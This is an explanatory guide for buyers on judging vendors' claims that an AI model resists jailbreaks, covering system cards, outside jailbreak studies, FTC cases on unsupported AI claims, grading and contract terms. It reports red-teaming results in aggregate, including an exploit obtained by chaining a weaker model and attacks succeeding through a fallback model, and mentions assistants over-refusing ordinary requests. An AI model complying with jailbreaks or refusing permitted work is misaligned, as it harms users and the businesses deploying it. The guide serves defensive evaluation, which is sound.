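Leading developers release each major model with a system card, a long document about the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The cards are useful to a buyer whose vendor builds on one of these models, but they report jailbreak resistance in different ways.

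For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold drop. But OpenAI chose the tests, and the percentage doesn't show how many tries each request got or how much useful help the other 8.5% produced. OpenAI also describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks, which it credits to new safety training techniques, and cites offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence. A customer will want the results of those tests, including results for GPT-6.2 if the product uses that newer model.

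For Claude Fable 5.1, also from September 2026, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The value of that statement depends on how hard testers looked, so the hours, requests and outcome of the testing are together much more informative than the word "robust". *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the system card, gives some of the detail. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and made 6,500 requests trying to get a working software exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and failed, but it obtained four exploits when it also used a second, weaker model.

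The same card shows why a buyer must ask which model actually answers. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, they may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran its attack tests on agents with this arrangement switched on:

| Test | Requests passed to a fallback model | Requests Fable 5.1 answered itself | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding attacker | 95% | 369 | 0 |
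| Stronger attacker | 64% | 2,826 | 0 |

A vendor could truthfully report no successful attack in 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1. But attacks in the second test succeeded through the fallback model, which may also receive some of a customer's requests. The safeguards had also removed the requests that looked most dangerous, so the ones Fable 5.1 answered were probably easier than average to handle safely. Testing the model, safeguards and fallback together, as Anthropic did, gives the customer a more realistic result.

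Safeguards can also change a product's usefulness. Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9% on a test of difficult computing tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier cyber safeguards intervened. A vendor that quotes the Mythos score for ability and Fable's results for safety is describing two products. The question of which product a score describes also arises with the next release, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Fable 5.2 system card has separate sections on safeguards and on prompt injection in agents, so a buyer should check which section a quoted figure comes from.

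Some published figures cover only one attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 after US export controls, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique behind those controls "in over 99% of cases". That is good evidence about the known technique, but very little about new ones.

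OpenAI and Anthropic support these jailbreak claims with refusal rates, attack counts and human testing. None of the figures above is a PGD or AutoAttack score. A vendor that builds on either company's model should be able to supply the same kinds of evidence for its own product.

Outside tests can fill some of the gaps. Conley and Chang attacked 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt:

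| Model | Success with single messages | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

The first two models look almost equal in single-message tests, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on the other. For Amazon's Nova Lite, however, the success rate was almost 35 points lower in conversations than with single messages. The second column shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Each conversation included about five attacks, so this isn't the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak.

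Reasoning mode, a setting that customers may never see, had an even larger effect. Turning it on lowered the success rate in conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast by almost 45 points. These models are now old, and Conley and Chang tested them without the filters or system prompts of a finished product. Still, a vendor that quotes a system card should say whether its product uses the settings from the test.

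### Liability for claims without evidence

In the United States, a vendor can get into legal trouble over a robustness claim that nobody has proved false. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against IntelliVision, a seller of face recognition software. According to the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), IntelliVision's customers included manufacturers and large integrators, and its parent company used the software in a home security system.

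IntelliVision claimed that its anti-spoofing technology ensured that a photo or video could not fool the system. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. It also challenged the company's claims of top accuracy, zero gender or racial bias, and training on millions of faces. According to the complaint, the training pictures showed about 100,000 people, and the company used software to create variants of those pictures.

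The anti-spoofing charge is the closest parallel to the claim "resists jailbreaks". The FTC objected that the company had made a categorical promise without enough testing. It didn't have to show that anyone had fooled the product with a photograph.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chairman of the FTC, wrote separately about IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias". He argued that because the company hadn't defined "bias", it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of the word. A customer could take "resists jailbreaks" to mean that the assistant withstands known prompts, persistent strangers or expert attackers. On Ferguson's reasoning, a vendor that means only known prompts should say so.

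IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final by a vote of 5 to 0. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids the company to make claims about effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. The company must also keep detailed records, which adapt well to a jailbreak test:

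| What IntelliVision must record | Equivalent for a jailbreak test |
|---|---|
| Dates and results of all tests | Every run, including those that went badly |
| Method | Attacks, attempts, attackers' access and judge |
| Source and number of images | Source and number of harmful requests |
| Techniques used to modify the images | Ways in which attackers disguised or adapted requests |
| Information that contradicts or qualifies the results | Known jailbreaks, failed retests and outside reports |

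The requirement for a generally accepted method is harder to meet for jailbreaks, because chat models have no equivalent of AutoAttack.

A later case is even closer to the invented vendor's mistake. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, and that its developers had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing effectively. Workado still marketed it for blog posts and other everyday text. The FTC has since finalized an order that bars the company from advertising the tool's effectiveness without competent evidence.

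Claims to business customers carry the same risk. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" marketing service they had allegedly misrepresented to customers. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, sees the case as a sign that the FTC will act when deceptive AI claims harm businesses, not only individual consumers. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, adds that a company can be liable for supplying misleading sales material that another firm then uses. A buyer who plans to resell the assistant should therefore be careful about repeating the vendor's claim.

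None of these three cases concerned jailbreaks, and all ended in settlements, so we can only infer how the FTC would treat a misplaced AutoAttack score. Its priorities also change. It has set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, but it still targets inflated claims about AI products, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers (SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Its spokesperson declined to comment further, so it isn't clear whether the investigation covers security claims.

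### The invented claim, phrase by phrase

The invented vendor claimed, "Our assistant is hardened with PGD adversarial training and reaches 71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so it resists jailbreaks." Suppose a buyer asks about each phrase in this claim and the vendor answers honestly.

"Our assistant" consists of a language model from a large supplier, a system prompt, a text filter and an image filter that checks customers' uploads. Only the image filter has had adversarial training, so the claim describes one of four components. A harmful request that a customer types never passes through that filter.

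The disclosure's phrase "is hardened with PGD adversarial training" is true of the classifier that the vendor downloaded, which university researchers had trained at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The vendor then retrained it, without adversarial examples, to recognise its own categories of banned images. This retraining may have removed much of the robustness, but nobody has checked whether it did.

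The claim "reaches 71% robust accuracy" comes from the downloaded model's entry on a public leaderboard. The test used the 10,000 small CIFAR-10 test pictures, with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The score is respectable for that test, but the vendor's customers upload large photographs of damaged goods, and the product no longer uses the CIFAR-10 labels.

"Under AutoAttack" is the best part of the claim. The leaderboard's maintainers ran all four attacks themselves, so the vendor could not choose a weak test. But they tested the original classifier, and the vendor has never run AutoAttack on the retrained filter. That filter has only two labels, so testing it would require a modified version of the suite.

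"So" joins a result about labels on pictures to a conclusion about replies to harmful requests. No better image score could repair that step.

The vendor has no test to support its claim that "it resists jailbreaks". It has no list of harmful requests, no record of attempts and no success rate. It may have relied on its supplier's system card, which covers the language model under the supplier's settings.

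An accurate disclosure would read, "We built our image filter from a classifier that scored 71% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. We have not tested our version under attack, and we have not tested the assistant against jailbreaks." The assistant might still resist jailbreaks, but the buyer has no evidence of that yet.

### An evasive answer and a sufficient one

A less honest vendor might answer the same questions like this: "Security is our highest priority. We test our models rigorously in line with NIST AI 100-2 and the EU AI Act, and our 71% AutoAttack score is among the best in the world. For security reasons, we can't share further details."

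This reply contains no jailbreak result. It cites a taxonomy and a law as if they were tests, and it repeats the 71% without naming the component it refers to. The appeal to secrecy is reasonable for working attack prompts, but the product version, the number of attempts and the success rate would give an attacker little help.

A sufficient answer, again with invented numbers, might be: "The 71% figure is for a classifier we have since modified, and we have removed the sentence from our website. In October an outside firm attacked version 4.2 of the assistant with your system prompt and all filters on. Its testers knew how the filters worked and spent 120 hours. They tried 300 harmful requests up to 20 times each, and people checked every apparent success. The assistant complied at least once with 18 requests, or 6%. Nine of those were among the 60 requests about fraud. The same version refused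 30 of 2,000 ordinary customer messages. You can read the full report except the attack prompts under a confidentiality agreement."

The second answer is far more useful because it includes a failure rate. With the usual margin of error, the overall rate is about 3% to 9% for similar requests and attackers. For fraud, the observed rate is 15%, with a range of roughly 6% to 24%. A clothing shop might accept these rates, while a bank would probably ask for more work on fraud and a larger retest. The buyer could also ask what happens in attempts 21 to 100, or how a different team of testers would do.

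### Questions in order of value

A buyer who can get only a few answers should start at the top of this list.

1. How often did attackers jailbreak the exact version we would use, with our system prompt, settings and filters?
2. Who attacked it, what did they know, how long did they spend, and did they adapt to the safeguards?
3. What were the worst results for a single attack and for a single category of harm?
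4. How many tries did each request get, and who judged the replies?
5. How many ordinary requests did the same version refuse?
6. Which models can answer our users, including fallbacks, and what has changed since the test?
7. Which jailbreaks do you know of that still work?
8. For any image-robustness score, what were the component, pictures, norm, radius, clean accuracy and attacks, and who ran the test?

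The first two questions lead the list because a vendor that can't answer them has no evidence for its claim. The question about known jailbreaks is also a good test of candour. A vendor may know of none in a new version, but one that has never found any probably hasn't looked very hard. The image score comes last unless the product accepts pictures, in which case the buyer should add image attacks to the first question.

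### How to grade the answers

A simple scale is enough:

| Grade | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, or a result for a different product or a different kind of attack |
| 1 | A figure without the conditions of the test |
| 2 | A figure with its conditions, from the vendor's own test |
| 3 | The same, with records that an outsider could check and with unfavourable results included |

The evasive vendor scores 0 on the first seven questions and at most 1 on the last. The sufficient answer scores 3 on the first two questions if the report supports it, but 0 on the question about known jailbreaks, because the vendor didn't say whether it had fixed the methods that worked in October.

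Buyers shouldn't add up the grades, because a vendor could get many points for a well-documented image test and a low refusal rate, and the total would hide the lack of any jailbreak test. It is better to require at least 2 on the first two questions before counting the other grades. For a product that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale fraud, buyers should insist on 3.

The vendor may have hired the outside testing firm, restricted its access or published only the most favorable result, so an outside test doesn't automatically get the top grade. The buyer should ask whether the testers were free to report everything they found, and ask to see the instructions they received.

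### Contract terms

Even a good answer goes out of date when the model changes or attackers find a new method. In its news release on Vassilev's proof about guardrails, NIST recommends a constant search for new attacks, continuous updates, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly. A contract can turn these into duties:

| Term | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Definition | A written test for what counts as a jailbreak, and a named person or firm to settle disputes |
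| Right to test | The buyer, or a firm it hires, may attack the product through agreed accounts without a ban or a breach of the terms of use |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of changes to the model, fallback models, filters or standing instructions, or prompt notice afterwards for urgent fixes |
| Retesting | The same requests, judge and settings for every new version, plus fresh adaptive attacks |
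| New jailbreaks | Notice within a fixed number of days of any method that works on the product, with its severity and the state of the repair |
| Remedy | The right to stay on the old version, suspend the service or leave without penalty if results cross an agreed limit |

The definition of a jailbreak matters because the parties may disagree about whether one has occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. A buyer and vendor can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on examples of replies that count as jailbreaks and replies that don't.

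The vendor may not control the model it sells. If a supplier can replace the model at any time, the vendor can't promise buyers notice of a change unless the supplier has agreed by contract to notify the vendor. The buyer should ask whether the vendor can keep the product on one version of the model, and how long the supplier will keep that version available.

The limit in the remedy should allow for chance. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the success rate rises by more than 3 points in one of the most vulnerable areas, but they sent about 2,000 single messages to each model. With 300 requests in each test and a true rate of 6%, two separate tests of an unchanged product could easily differ by 3 points, because the 95% margin for the difference is about 3.8 points. Reusing the same requests or testing more of them would reduce that margin.

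A contract shouldn't ask for a guarantee that the assistant can't be jailbroken, because no vendor could honour it. A buyer can enforce a promise to test, report and repair.

### What a small buyer can do

A small firm with no security staff and little power to change a standard contract can still email the first two questions to the vendor and keep the reply with a copy of the original claim. Written answers make vendors more careful and are useful evidence in a later dispute.

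The firm can then look up the underlying model in published test results. Cisco keeps a public leaderboard that covers more models than the 15 in Conley and Chang's study, and FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis also publish tests. These results can rule out a supplier whose model does badly on every test, but they don't measure the finished product. The firm should match the version number exactly, and ask the vendor for it if the product's documentation doesn't give one.

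A few hours of testing will catch gross failures. With the vendor's permission, an employee could send 100 typical customer messages, with personal details removed, and 20 plainly worded requests that the assistant should refuse. If the assistant refuses a dozen of the ordinary messages, the firm has found a serious problem. The firm learns less if the assistant refuses all 20 harmful requests, because the true rate of compliance with similar requests could still be about 14% and the test included no jailbreaks.

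When good evidence isn't available, the firm can limit the damage a successful jailbreak could do. It can deny the assistant access to payments and customer records, require a person to approve refunds, limit the number of messages per account, and keep a way to switch the assistant off. Several small customers of one vendor could also ask together for an outside test and share the report, since the vendor might pay for a test to keep twenty contracts even if it wouldn't to win one.
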